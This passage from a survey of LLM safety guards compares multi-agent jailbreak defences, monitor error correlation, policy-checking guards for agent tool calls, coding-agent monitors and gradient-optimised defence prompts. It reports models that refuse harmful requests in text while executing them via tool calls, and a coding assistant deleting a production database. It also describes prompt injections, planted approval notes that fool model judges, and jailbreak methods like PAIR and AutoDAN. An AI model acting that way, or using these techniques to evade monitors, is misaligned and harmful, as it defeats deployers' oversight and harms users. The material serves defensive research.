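Letting either monitor block a reply catches more harm but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but catches less harm. A majority vote of three improves both rates compared with a single monitor. But if the monitors all made the same mistakes, every row would show 80% detection and 5% false alarms, and the extra monitors would use more compute without improving either rate.

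In AutoDefense, the judge reads what the earlier agents wrote instead of counting votes, so an early mistake can affect the verdict. The probability argument therefore fits AegisLLM better, since either of its monitors can lead to a refusal.

### What happened when AutoDefense split the task

Zeng and colleagues collected 1,950 replies from GPT-3.5 by asking it 390 harmful questions five times each, with the jailbreak described above. A keyword filter followed by GPT-4 judged 55.74% of these attempts successful without a defence. To measure false positives, they used 1,000 ordinary requests and replies from Alpaca, a public set of instructions.

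A single agent provided most of the protection. With LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, it cut the attack success rate to 9.44%. Self Defense, an earlier method that also asks one model whether a reply is harmful, cut it only to 43.64%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to their three-step procedure. Dividing those steps among three agents lowered the rate further, to 7.95%, which is 29 fewer successes out of 1,950.

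With other models, moving from one agent to three often improved one error rate and worsened the other. This could mean that the system had become better at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, or only that it had become stricter or more lenient. A measure from signal detection theory, called d′ ("d-prime"), helps to separate the two:

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false positive rate)

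Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. A higher *d′* means the guard is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. A guard that catches 84% of harmful items and flags 16% of harmless ones has a *d′* of about 2. If its developer raises the threshold so that it catches 50% and flags 2.3%, *d′* is still about 2.

The table applies this to five of the nine models. The detection rate is the share of successful jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 that the defence stopped, so a fall in the attack success rate from 55.74% to 7.95% gives a detection rate of about 86%.

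| Model behind the agents | Attack success, one agent → three | False positives, one agent → three | *d′*, one agent → three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 9.44% → 7.95% | 9.24% → 6.76% | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.87% → 3.13% | 17.16% → 37.32% | 1.8 → 1.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 11.69% → 6.05% | 3.00% → 13.12% | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% → 13.95% | 4.44% → 0.96% | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.33% → 22.31% | 37.84% → 2.40% | 1.0 → 2.2 |

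LLaMA-2-13B let through fewer attacks and blocked fewer harmless replies. LLaMA-2-7B let through far fewer attacks, but mostly because it had become stricter, and it blocked 37 of every 100 harmless replies. GPT-3.5 became more lenient. LLaMA-2-70B got worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones.

The other four models gained between 0.2 and 0.8, so *d′* rose for eight of the nine. This gives some support to dividing the task, but small differences mean little because *d′* assumes that scores for harmful and harmless items follow bell curves with equal spread. The results only partly fit the idea that weaker models gain most. Vicuna-7B gained by far the most, but LLaMA-2-7B, which is the same size, gained almost nothing.

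Two further tests suggest that the benefit of extra agents is modest. When Zeng and colleagues protected Vicuna-13B from a role-play attack, 5.23% of attempts succeeded with one agent and 5.38% with three. When they protected Mixtral from the original attack, the figures were 10.31% and 9.84%, a smaller gap than the variation of about 1.5 points in the single agent's result. Three agents did give steadier results.

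The stocks case is ambiguous in the same way as the error rates. Zeng and colleagues present it as a sign of better reasoning, since the single-agent system approved the reply and the three-agent system rejected it. But the reply named five of the best-known companies in the world, and a system that was merely stricter would also have rejected it.

The clearest improvement for LLaMA-2-7B came when Zeng and colleagues added a different model, Llama Guard, as a fourth agent and gave it the reply together with the inferred requests. False positives fell from 37.32% to 6.80%, while attack success rose from 3.13% to 11.08%. Compared with the single agent, the four-agent system let through about as many attacks and blocked fewer than half as many harmless replies. Its *d′* was 2.3, compared with 1.9 for three agents that all used LLaMA-2-7B.

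AutoDefense did much worse in an outside test. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran it at its default settings on jailbreaks that had drawn a confirmed harmful reply from ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model. It caught 47.3% of them, while Llama Guard 4, which read both requests and replies, caught 64.8%. The questions, target model and judge all differed from the original experiment, so no single cause explains the drop. Still, Zeng and colleagues had expected the type of attack to matter little, because their agents never see the prompt. Their main results came from one combination of jailbreak techniques, while Chang and colleagues used about ten kinds of attack.

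### Do separate agents make separate mistakes?

AutoDefense normally runs every role on the same model, and AegisLLM can too. The agents then have different instructions but the same training, so they may make the same mistakes.

In one of AutoDefense's failures, a user asked for jokes to tell at a roast of a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair, and GPT-3.5 supplied some. When the agents ran on Vicuna-13B, the intention analyser described the jokes as light-hearted and found no harmful intent, and the system let them through. When the agents ran on LLaMA-2-13B, the system blocked the jokes. Over the whole test, dividing the task among three Vicuna-13B agents did not lower attack success, which was 26.00% with one agent and 26.15% with three.

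*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a related problem in systems whose agents debate a verdict. Agents that rely only on their model's own knowledge can confidently state false safety facts. They can also drift from the deployer's rules towards the model's default idea of what is harmful. More debate doesn't help much if none of the agents has access to the policy.

Using models from different companies ought to reduce the overlap, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured by how much. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth:

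*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges gave 1.96, and at a correlation of 0.391 no number of judges could exceed about 2.6.

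All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A deployer might not know in advance which model is best, so using a panel can still reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

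Kohli's judges all answered the same question about the same text, and they were not judging safety. Monitors with different roles may overlap less, particularly if one reads the request and the other reads the reply.

Chang and colleagues' own system, GuardrailAgent, offers a limited test of that. It has one agent for requests and one for replies, both running on GPT-4.1-mini, and each compares what it reads with stored examples of past attacks. The request agent missed 13.7% of the confirmed jailbreaks. The reply agent caught only 15.9% of those misses, which raised the share caught from 86.3% to 88.5%. Llama Guard 4's reply check similarly caught 13.7% of the attacks its request check had missed. Either the reply checks were weak in general or the attacks that got past the request checks were also hard for the reply checks to catch. In both systems, the second check added much less than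 independent errors would suggest.

### AegisLLM's jailbreak results

Cai and colleagues tested AegisLLM with Llama-3-8B on StrongREJECT, where lower scores are better, and on PHTest, to check for false refusals.

| Defence | StrongREJECT score (0 to 1) | PHTest prompts refused in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 7.1% |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.039 | 13.9% |
| Self-Examination | 0.030 | 46.0% |
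| Self-Reminders | 0.015 | 55.7% |

The paper's headline result is a "51% improvement" on StrongREJECT, measured relative to the starting score. The score fell by 0.04, from 0.078 to 0.038, on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended model already gave attackers little help, so there was little room for improvement. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3 improved the score by 50% and Self-Reminders by 81%.

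AegisLLM's main advantage was how few harmless requests it refused. Self-Reminders, which adds text to the user's prompt telling the model to behave responsibly, had the best StrongREJECT score but refused more than half of the harmless requests in PHTest. Its results depended heavily on where the text went. Cai and colleagues' main comparison puts the reminder before the request. With the reminder after the request, full refusals fell to 21.5% and the StrongREJECT score, where lower is better, rose to 0.041. Both figures are still worse than AegisLLM's.

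Llama Guard 3 comes closer to AegisLLM, with almost the same StrongREJECT score and six percentage points more refusals on PHTest. The range in the paper's abstract, 18% to 55% of PHTest refused by comparable methods, excludes it. The comparison also favours AegisLLM because software had tuned its orchestrator's and evaluator's instructions on 50 prompts from each benchmark, while an off-the-shelf guard gets no such tuning.

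How much the number of agents contributed is hard to judge because the comparison has no single monitor with instructions tuned like AegisLLM's. Self-Examination, a single monitor that reads the reply, refused 46.0% of PHTest, but it used generic instructions. Under AegisLLM's sample instructions, monitors should allow legitimate research and education. Better wording could therefore account for much of the difference.

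AegisLLM also fully complied with 88.5% of PHTest prompts, compared with 85.8% for the undefended model. This is odd, because monitors that can only block an answer shouldn't make the target model more helpful. Part of the change may come from the template that AegisLLM puts around each request, or from chance variation in the replies.

The average score also doesn't show how well AegisLLM handles strong attacks. Cai and colleagues picked the 15 StrongREJECT attacks that worked best on the undefended model and tuned the system on five examples of each. It then refused 73.0% of those attacks and 10.3% of PHTest prompts. When they tuned it on examples of only five of the attacks, it refused 60.7% of the full set.

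### What the extra agents cost

Zeng and colleagues timed AutoDefense with LLaMA-2-13B on a single high-end graphics processor. One agent took 2.81 seconds per reply, two took 5.53 and three took 6.95. They attribute the single agent's speed partly to its tendency to skip reasoning steps. The three-agent system therefore differed in both the number of agents and the amount of reasoning, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

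GuardrailAgent's request check took 6.8 seconds and its reply check another 3.6, most of it waiting for the model provider's servers. Chang and colleagues put the price per query at about $0.006 if the request agent blocks it and $0.009 if both agents run. A service with a million harmless queries a day would pay about $9,000 a day for the checks. Anthropic's probe adds almost nothing to the cost of most exchanges.

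Monitoring agents could also serve as a later stage that checks only suspicious items. In *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, Shavit (2026) suggests this role for RLM-JB, a procedure for screening inputs. In RLM-JB, a main model decodes any disguised text and splits the input into overlapping pieces. Other model calls screen each piece, and the main model combines the findings so that it can detect an attack spread across several parts of the input.

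Shavit compared GPT-5.2 reading an input in one pass with the same model following this procedure. The detection rate rose from 59.57% to 98%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.67% to 2%. This large gain in discrimination came from dividing up the text, without needing several opinions on the same text. The evidence has weaknesses. The attacks were all in the style of one automated method, AutoDAN, and a language model wrote the harmless prompts. The one-pass results also contain an error, since they list 100% precision alongside false positives.

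None of these 2026 comparisons gives both sides equal compute. RLM-JB took up to three times as long as the single pass, and Kohli's panel used nine model calls but did no better than its best member. A fair test would give the single monitor the same compute, through either a larger model or more reasoning, and compare detection rates at the same false positive rate. Running one small guard several times and taking a vote would probably be a poor use of that compute, since Na found that this rarely changed the verdict.

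## Guards that check an agent's actions

An agent can do harm through a tool call whose text looks harmless. For example, `transfer(to="J. Smith", amount=400)` contains no words that a text classifier is trained to flag. The call is appropriate if the account holder asked for the payment, theft if the instruction came from a sentence hidden in an invoice, and a duplicate payment if the agent has already paid Smith. A guard that checks actions therefore needs information about who asked for the call, what has already happened and what the tool will do.

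Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, measured how well models use information about who requested an action. Ray took one tool call from each of 123 AgentDojo tasks and wrote two contexts for it. In one, the user gave the instruction. In the other, the same instruction appeared in text returned by a tool, which has no authority. The call was identical in both, so a guard that read only the call could do no better than chance. A judge with 3 billion parameters that also read the context gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 7 billion parameters did so in 97%, so the context contained enough information to tell the two versions apart, but the smaller model hardly used it.

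### Why text guards miss harmful actions

Ray also ran Llama Guard 3 on two sets of agent tasks. On a hand-made set of 60 tool calls, which included destructive commands and leaks of personal data, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo it flagged 54% of the 35 attackers' goals and 10% of the users' tasks.

The AgentDojo items were plain-text instructions, with no tool call and no record of where the instruction came from. Some of the attackers' goals read like ordinary requests, which a guard would struggle to recognise as attacks from the text alone. Missing context therefore explains part of the drop from 85% to 54%. Ray also attributes the drop to Llama Guard's training on categories of harmful content, which only partly overlap with the ways an agent can break a policy.

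Llama Guard 3, a content-moderation model, caught very few violations of permission rules when Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested it in *GuardAgent*. It caught 5 of 162 violations in a test where hospital staff requested records that their role did not allow them to open, and 2 of 100 in a test of web tasks such as hiring a car for a user with no driving licence.

A model's text is also a poor guide to its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a harmful request in its reply while carrying it out through a tool call. They counted 219 such cases even when system prompts stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a similar gap across 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, a model carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

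Cartagena and Teixeira also tested "governance contracts", a control that acts while the agent runs. It reduced information leaks in all six models but did not detectably reduce attempts at forbidden calls. An output classifier that read only the reply would not catch these attempts either, because the reply would be a polite refusal. The system in *Persona Guardrail*, which Uber runs in production, has this limitation by design, because it checks the user's request and the final reply but not the actions in between.

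### Judging an action against written rules

One remedy is to have a model compare each proposed action with the deployer's rules. GuardAgent was an early system of this type. Xiang and colleagues used it to protect EHRAgent, which answers questions from hospital staff by writing code that reads databases of intensive-care patients. Written rules list the databases and columns that physicians, nurses and administrators may read. If an administrator asks for a patient's lab results, GuardAgent checks whether the rules let administrators read the data that EHRAgent's code would use.

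1. GuardAgent reads the rules, the request and EHRAgent's log, and writes a plan for checking them against each other.
2. It turns the plan into a short Python program, with the help of a stored example and a ready-made function for checking access.
3. The program compares the databases that EHRAgent wants to read with those open to administrators, and finds that the lab database is not on the list.
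4. GuardAgent denies the request and names the database.

GuardAgent uses a program because a model that makes the comparison in prose may alter the rules. In one case, a nurse's question required the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses may not read the diagnosis database. A model that gave its verdict directly added "diagnosis" to the nurse's list of permitted databases and approved the request. GuardAgent's program used the original list and denied the request.

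Across four underlying models, GuardAgent correctly judged 98.4% to 99.1% of the hospital cases and 83.5% to 93.0% of the web cases. Writing code added little on the hospital cases, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.4% when it gave its verdict directly and 99.1% with code. The difference was larger on the web cases, 80.5% against 93.0%. Putting the rules in the agent's own prompt worked worst. EHRAgent with GPT-4 then correctly answered only 3.2% of the hospital questions it should have answered.

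A model still has to translate the rule into code, and if it misreads the rule, the program will apply the wrong rule. GPT-4 did worst on a rule that restricts searches for films, music and videos to users in certain countries, because it failed to connect long, detailed requests with such a broad rule.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent guard that gives the agent a chance to correct itself. Before each tool call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs three checks in parallel, looking for invalid or missing arguments, a required tool that the agent has skipped, and redundant calls. The guard can pass the call, block it or return feedback. After two failed retries, it blocks the call and alerts a person.

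Naik and colleagues tested this guard on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151 without the guard. Adding the guard led the agent to pass 30 of the scenarios it had failed and fail two it had passed. Across six models, the guard raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points, while safety instructions in the system prompt changed the score by −0.3 to +5.5 points.

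These figures mostly reflect the agent's competence. A typical failure was creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts, and only 182 scenarios contained a deliberate complication, which might be a prompt injection or missing data. The "0.5% false positive rate" that Naik and colleagues report counts only the two spoiled successes out of 429. It omits correct calls that the guard wrongly questioned and the agent then got through on a retry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the scenarios and graded the results, which may favour a guard that runs on the same model. Most of the paper's authors work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

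### How blocking changes what the agent does next

When a guard blocks a chatbot's reply, the exchange usually ends, but an agent will often try something else when a tool call fails. Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes containing prompt injections, with and without a guard model that scored each tool call and blocked the risky ones.

| Guard | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
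|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Lenient (7-billion-parameter judge) | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Strict (3-billion-parameter judge) | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The strict guard stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a guard, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient guard's reduction in successful attacks could be due to chance.

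Ray then repeated 389 episodes and compared each with the same episode run without a guard. The strict guard prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was present. The lenient guard prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Blocking one call had changed what the agent did next, sometimes leading it into a different attack. A detection rate measured on recorded calls doesn't include this effect, so a guard for agents also needs a test in which the agent can react to blocked calls.

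Attackers can also try to persuade a model judge. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rates of eight of the eleven judges clearly rose, by 20 to 60 percentage points at the same threshold. Gemma 2 9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%.

### Letting a program decide

A note like that has no effect on a guard that never treats such text as evidence. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes one built in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. (LEANGUARD is unrelated to LeanGuard, Na's text classifier.) People write and review the policy in advance, and a program applies it to every tool call before the call runs.

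A policy consists of permits, requirements and forbids. The program allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no applicable forbid holds) and (no check returns an error)

The rules can refer to the history of the conversation as well as the current state of the deployer's records. They refer to the past with three operators. *Previous* means something held at the last relevant event, *once* means it happened at some earlier point, and *since* means a condition has held ever since an earlier event.

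The final condition in the formula makes the guard "fail-closed", meaning it denies a call when it cannot complete a check. Suppose a rule allows a refund unless the order is under dispute, and the order's record fails to load. A program that treats missing data as "no dispute" might pay the refund. LEANGUARD treats missing data as an error and denies the refund.

One of the retail rules says that an exchange requires the customer's confirmation of that exact exchange. In simplified form:

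allow exchange *x* only if *once*(the customer confirmed *x*) and nothing has used that confirmation

The history below is based on the paper's example, in which an attacker wants the agent to charge the price difference to a gift card.

| Event | Unused confirmation of this exchange? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the order, and the tool's output includes a planted note saying that the customer has approved the gift card | No | The read goes ahead, and the note does not count as a confirmation |
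| The agent proposes the exchange, charged to the gift card | No | Denied, with a hint to ask the customer |
| The customer confirms the exchange, charged to their own card, on a trusted screen | Yes | The guard records the confirmation |
| The agent proposes the exchange, charged to the customer's card | Yes | Allowed, which uses up the confirmation |
| The agent sends the same call again | No | Denied |

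The guard records each allowed call before the tool runs, so the customer doesn't pay twice if the shop's system is slow to respond and the agent tries again.

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that, for every possible history, the program's decision matches the mathematical definition of the policy. The proof rules out bugs in how the program combines the rules, but it cannot show that the rules are right.

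### What LEANGUARD prevented and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues first used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telephone companies. They ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. Without the guard, the agents made 33 calls that broke the formal policy and changed a record, and possibly more, because the researchers could not check consent afterwards. With the guard, they made none, which was guaranteed because LEANGUARD runs only the calls that its policy allows.

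For a more independent measure, a model checked episodes for violations of the benchmark's policy as written in ordinary language. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 6.5% of guarded ones. The model made mistakes, such as flagging roaming activations that the guard had allowed because the customer's line was abroad. Even so, the fall suggests that the formal rules captured a fair part of the written policy, though far from all of it.

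Overall task success fell slightly, from 72.7% without the guard to 70.9% when its denials included an explanation. It fell to 68.9% when the denials stated only that the call had not run. Success on retail tasks fell further, from 73.9% to 66.0% with explanations. Explanations also reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less.

The researchers also used Lean to look for a permitted version of a denied call, such as a refund to the original payment method. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials that a change of arguments could fix, typically in two milliseconds. They ran this search on recorded calls, so no agent has yet received one of these corrections.

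On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the attack success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct injections and from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect ones. But Sankar and colleagues had set the guard up as read-only, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the travel, finance and legal tests, no direct attacks succeeded, but neither did any harmless tasks, so those results don't show that the guard can tell the two apart.

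The telecom results are more informative, because harmless tasks there rarely involve changing a record. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. This is good evidence that the guard can protect an agent whose legitimate work stays within its permissions. A fair test of the other areas would need a policy that allows the changes users ask for.

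### What a formal rule cannot cover

LEANGUARD checks only tool calls, so it does not prevent harm in the agent's replies. In the 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded, it allowed no calls that changed anything. Instead, the agent misreported a bill, asked for a passport number under a false pretext or gave a manipulated diagnosis. An output classifier would have to catch such replies.

Some rules depend on what a text means. Enforcing "Never email personal data to an unapproved address" requires checking whether the address is on a list, which a program can do exactly, and whether the text contains personal data, which it cannot. Ray recommends using a program for whatever it can check exactly, such as spending limits and logins, and a model with a tested threshold for the rest.

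Ray proves that if a guard must decide before each irreversible step and never interfere with permitted behaviour, it can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite point. One such rule is "Never pay more than £500 a day", because a particular payment breaks the limit. The guard cannot enforce "Every payment must eventually receive a confirmation", because a missing confirmation could always still arrive.

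The guard also depends on information from people and other software. A model drafted the τ²-bench policies and people corrected them by hand, but the proofs would not reveal a wrong or missing rule. In those tests, another model stood in for the trusted confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. The three policies came to 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean for 43 tools, so a deployer with many changing tools would have a lot to write and maintain.

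Calls to general-purpose tools can be hard for a guard to assess. In the DTap tests, LEANGUARD could not determine the effect of 5,792 calls and blocked them all. Nearly half were general shell commands, which coding agents use often.

### Catching the harmful step in time

Coding agents therefore tend to need a monitor that can interpret what they are doing quickly enough to stop a harmful action before it happens. In July 2025, for example, an AI coding assistant deleted a start-up's production database during what should have been a routine task, and an alert after the deletion would have helped only with the investigation.

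Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, built a benchmark to measure this. It has 9,429 coding-agent runs, which language models wrote from 127 patterns of real or documented incidents. Each rogue run, in which the agent departs from its task in a harmful way, has a label for the step where it first goes wrong. A monitor reads each step before it runs, without access to later ones, and only its first flag counts. The early intervention rate is

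EIR = (rogue runs flagged at the first harmful step or up to three steps later) / (all rogue runs flagged)

A flag before the first harmful step earns no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

The main comparison used 108 rogue and 108 clean runs built from incidents not used to develop the monitors. The model judge was GPT-4.1-mini. The pattern rules were 847 regular expressions, which search for suspicious strings of code.

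| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | EIR | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| Patterns, with unclear steps sent to the judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The pattern rules had only a slightly lower detection rate than the judge, but they flagged nearly as many clean runs as rogue ones, so their *d′* was about 0.3, against 3.3 for the judge. Their flags on rogue runs came on average five steps before anything went wrong. Picking a step at random would have given an EIR of 0.24. Of the 108 rogue runs, the judge flagged 92 within the window and the pattern rules about 21.

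The combined monitor did badly because a pattern match alone could raise an alarm, without a check by the judge. In Anthropic's cascade, a flag from the lightweight first stage only triggers a second check.

The weakness of these patterns is little evidence against rules like LEANGUARD's. The patterns match strings that also occur in innocent code, whereas LEANGUARD checks records of what has happened and who approved it. LEANGUARD also decides whether to allow each call before it runs, so it either stops a forbidden call in time or misses it.

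Three steps is a generous window for some harms, since a database is gone one step after the command that deletes it. The judge's median delay, however, was zero. It was weakest on agents that gave themselves extra permissions (an EIR of 0.72) or leaked data (0.78), though each category had only about 18 rogue runs. In a separate test, the judge's EIR rose from 0.52 with only the current step to 0.59 with the previous five steps as well, but was 0.55 with the whole run.

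The judge's low false positive rate is less certain than its advantage in timing. The judge had a lower rate than the pattern rules on the smaller set, but on a larger set of 1,278 runs it flagged 36.4% of clean runs and the patterns flagged 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues consider the smaller set more reliable because the larger set's clean runs came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns. This explains the patterns' better result, but it explains less well why the judge's false positive rate was more than six times as high as on the smaller set. The judge still had better timing on the larger set, with an EIR of 0.59 against 0.26 for the patterns.

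## Defence prompts found by gradient methods

The guards described so far inspect a request, a reply or an action and decide whether to let it through. A defence prompt leaves that decision to the target model and is meant to make the model better at it. It needs no second model, and a prompt of 15 or 20 tokens adds almost no computation to a reply.

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the self-reminder, a well-known handwritten defence prompt. The method puts one reminder before the user's request ("You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!") and a similar one after it. Anyone who can add text to a request can use it, including a customer of a commercial model.

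Xie and colleagues tested it on 580 attacks, which combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with ten harmful tasks.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, self-reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86.7% | 69.6% |

Vicuna, an open model whose developers put little emphasis on safety training, remained very easy to attack. Xie and colleagues argue that this is because a reminder helps only if the model has already learned the values it refers to.

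ChatGPT did about as well with a self-reminder as without one on ordinary tasks such as translation and summarising. But those tasks contain few harmless requests that sound harmful. Self-reminders caused many false refusals on requests of that kind in PHTest.

A version of the reminder that praised ChatGPT did slightly better than the plain one, and reminders both before and after the request did better than a single reminder in either position. The best wording is hard to guess, so researchers have turned to automatic search. Some methods have a language model rewrite the prompt in plain language, while the ones below use gradients.

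### How the search works

A search cannot try every possible prompt, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁶⁷ different prompts of 15 tokens.

Gradient methods start from a loss, a number that is low when the model behaves as the developer wants. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The gradient shows how a small change in each of those numbers would change the loss, so it can guide the search for a better prompt. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights.

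If the defence has to be text, the search uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token, tests a sample of them and keeps the best. It cannot simply follow the gradient, because a point between two tokens' embeddings is usually not a token. The resulting text is often gibberish, but a deployer can paste it into a request to any model.

Another option is to adjust the embeddings directly, without requiring them to match real tokens. This allows finer changes, but the resulting vectors work with only one model, and commercial services typically accept only text. A defender can also insert a vector at a deeper layer, after the model has partly processed the request.

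| Form of the defence | Access needed to find it | Access needed to use it | Use on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Weights of the target model or a substitute | Ability to add text to the request | Possible, with varying results |
| Vectors in the input | Weights of the target model | Ability to replace input embeddings | Needs new training |
| Vector at a deeper layer | Weights of the target model | Ability to read and change activations during use | Needs new training |

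### Balancing refusals against helpful answers

A loss that rewarded only refusals would favour a prompt that made the model refuse everything. Most of these methods therefore use a two-sided objective, which also rewards helpful answers to harmless requests. For a defence prompt *p*,

*L*(*p*) = *α* × *L*(harmless) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(harmful)

Each part is the average of −ln *P*(wanted reply | *p*, request) over the training examples. The wanted reply is a refusal for a harmful request and a good answer for a harmless one. The developer chooses the weight *α*, between 0 and 1.

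Suppose the search has found two prompts. With prompt A, the probability of the wanted reply is 0.95 for harmful requests and 0.60 for harmless ones. With prompt B, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.90. (These numbers are invented, and the probability of a whole reply would be much smaller in practice.) Prompt A has a loss of 0.05 on harmful requests and 0.51 on harmless ones, while prompt B has losses of 0.29 and 0.11.

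| *α* | Total loss, prompt A | Total loss, prompt B | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.29 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | B |

The preference switches from the stricter prompt to the more lenient one when *α* is about 0.37. The weight therefore acts like a classifier's threshold, except that a deployer can change a threshold at any time but has to run the search again to change *α*.

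The choice of harmless examples matters as much as the weight. If they are all questions about recipes and train times, a prompt that makes the model refuse every request that mentions poison can still have a low loss.

### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the two-sided objective in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*. Their method, PAT, finds a 15-token prefix for the user's request. It alternates between improving the prefix and improving a simulated attacker's suffix, which tries to make the model comply. The defence side of each round has four steps:

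1. Put the current prefix in front of 25 harmful requests that carry the attacker's suffix, and in front of a sample of harmless questions.
2. For each position in the prefix, use the gradient of the refusal loss to shortlist 256 replacement tokens.
3. Make 512 copies of the prefix, each with a random replacement from the shortlists.
4. Calculate the two-sided loss for every copy and keep the best one.

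PAT runs 100 of these rounds. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from a collection of questions people typed into Bing.

Mo and colleagues tested the prefix against five kinds of attack, again using requests from AdvBench. The prefix reduced the average attack success rate from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. Attacks succeed considerably more often when the attacker knows about the prefix.

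The prefix also worked on models that were not used in the search. One of the attacks tested, PAIR, uses a language model to keep rewriting a request until the target complies. A prefix found on two Vicuna models cut PAIR's success rate from 63% to 5% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% on GPT-4. Because the prefix is text, Mo and colleagues could use it on OpenAI's models without access to the models' weights.

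They measured the effect on ordinary users with MMLU and MT-bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. Vicuna-7B's MT-bench score rose slightly, from 6.55 to 6.68, while GPT-4's fell from 9.32 to 8.77. MMLU scores fell by 0.3 points on Vicuna-7B and 1.5 on GPT-4. Neither test is designed to detect false refusals. In a separate experiment, lowering *α* made attacks less successful but also lowered Vicuna's MMLU score, as would be expected from the objective.

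The comparison with self-reminders is hard to trust. On Vicuna-7B, the reported success rates for all five attacks are the same with a self-reminder as with no defence, which would be a surprising coincidence in separate runs.

### Robust Prompt Optimization

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, describe the contest between attacker and defender as a minimax problem. The defender wants the suffix *p* that does best against the worst attack:

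*p*(best) = argmin over *p* of *L*(refusal | *A*(worst), *p*)

*A*(worst) = argmin over *A* of *L*(harmful reply | *A*, *p*)

"Argmin" means the choice that gives the lowest value. Both lines contain a minimum because the attacker and the defender each minimise their own loss, and an attack that lowers the attacker's loss tends to raise the defender's.

The method, RPO, searches for a 20-token suffix. Every 50 steps, it selects whichever of three kinds of attack works best against the current suffix. Between selections, it replaces tokens much as PAT does, but scores the candidates only on how likely they make a refusal. This is equivalent to setting *α* to 0, so nothing in the search directly discourages false refusals.

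Zhou and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2-7B, with 25 requests from AdvBench, and tried the suffix on six models. They tested it with 100 harmful behaviours from the benchmark JailbreakBench and 400 from HarmBench.

| Test | Vicuna-13B, attack success | GPT-4, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR on JailbreakBench | 82% → 16% | 50% → 6% |
| PAIR on HarmBench | 50.3% → 32.5% | 33.8% → 31.2% |
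| Average of six attacks on HarmBench | 48.0% → 29.6% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

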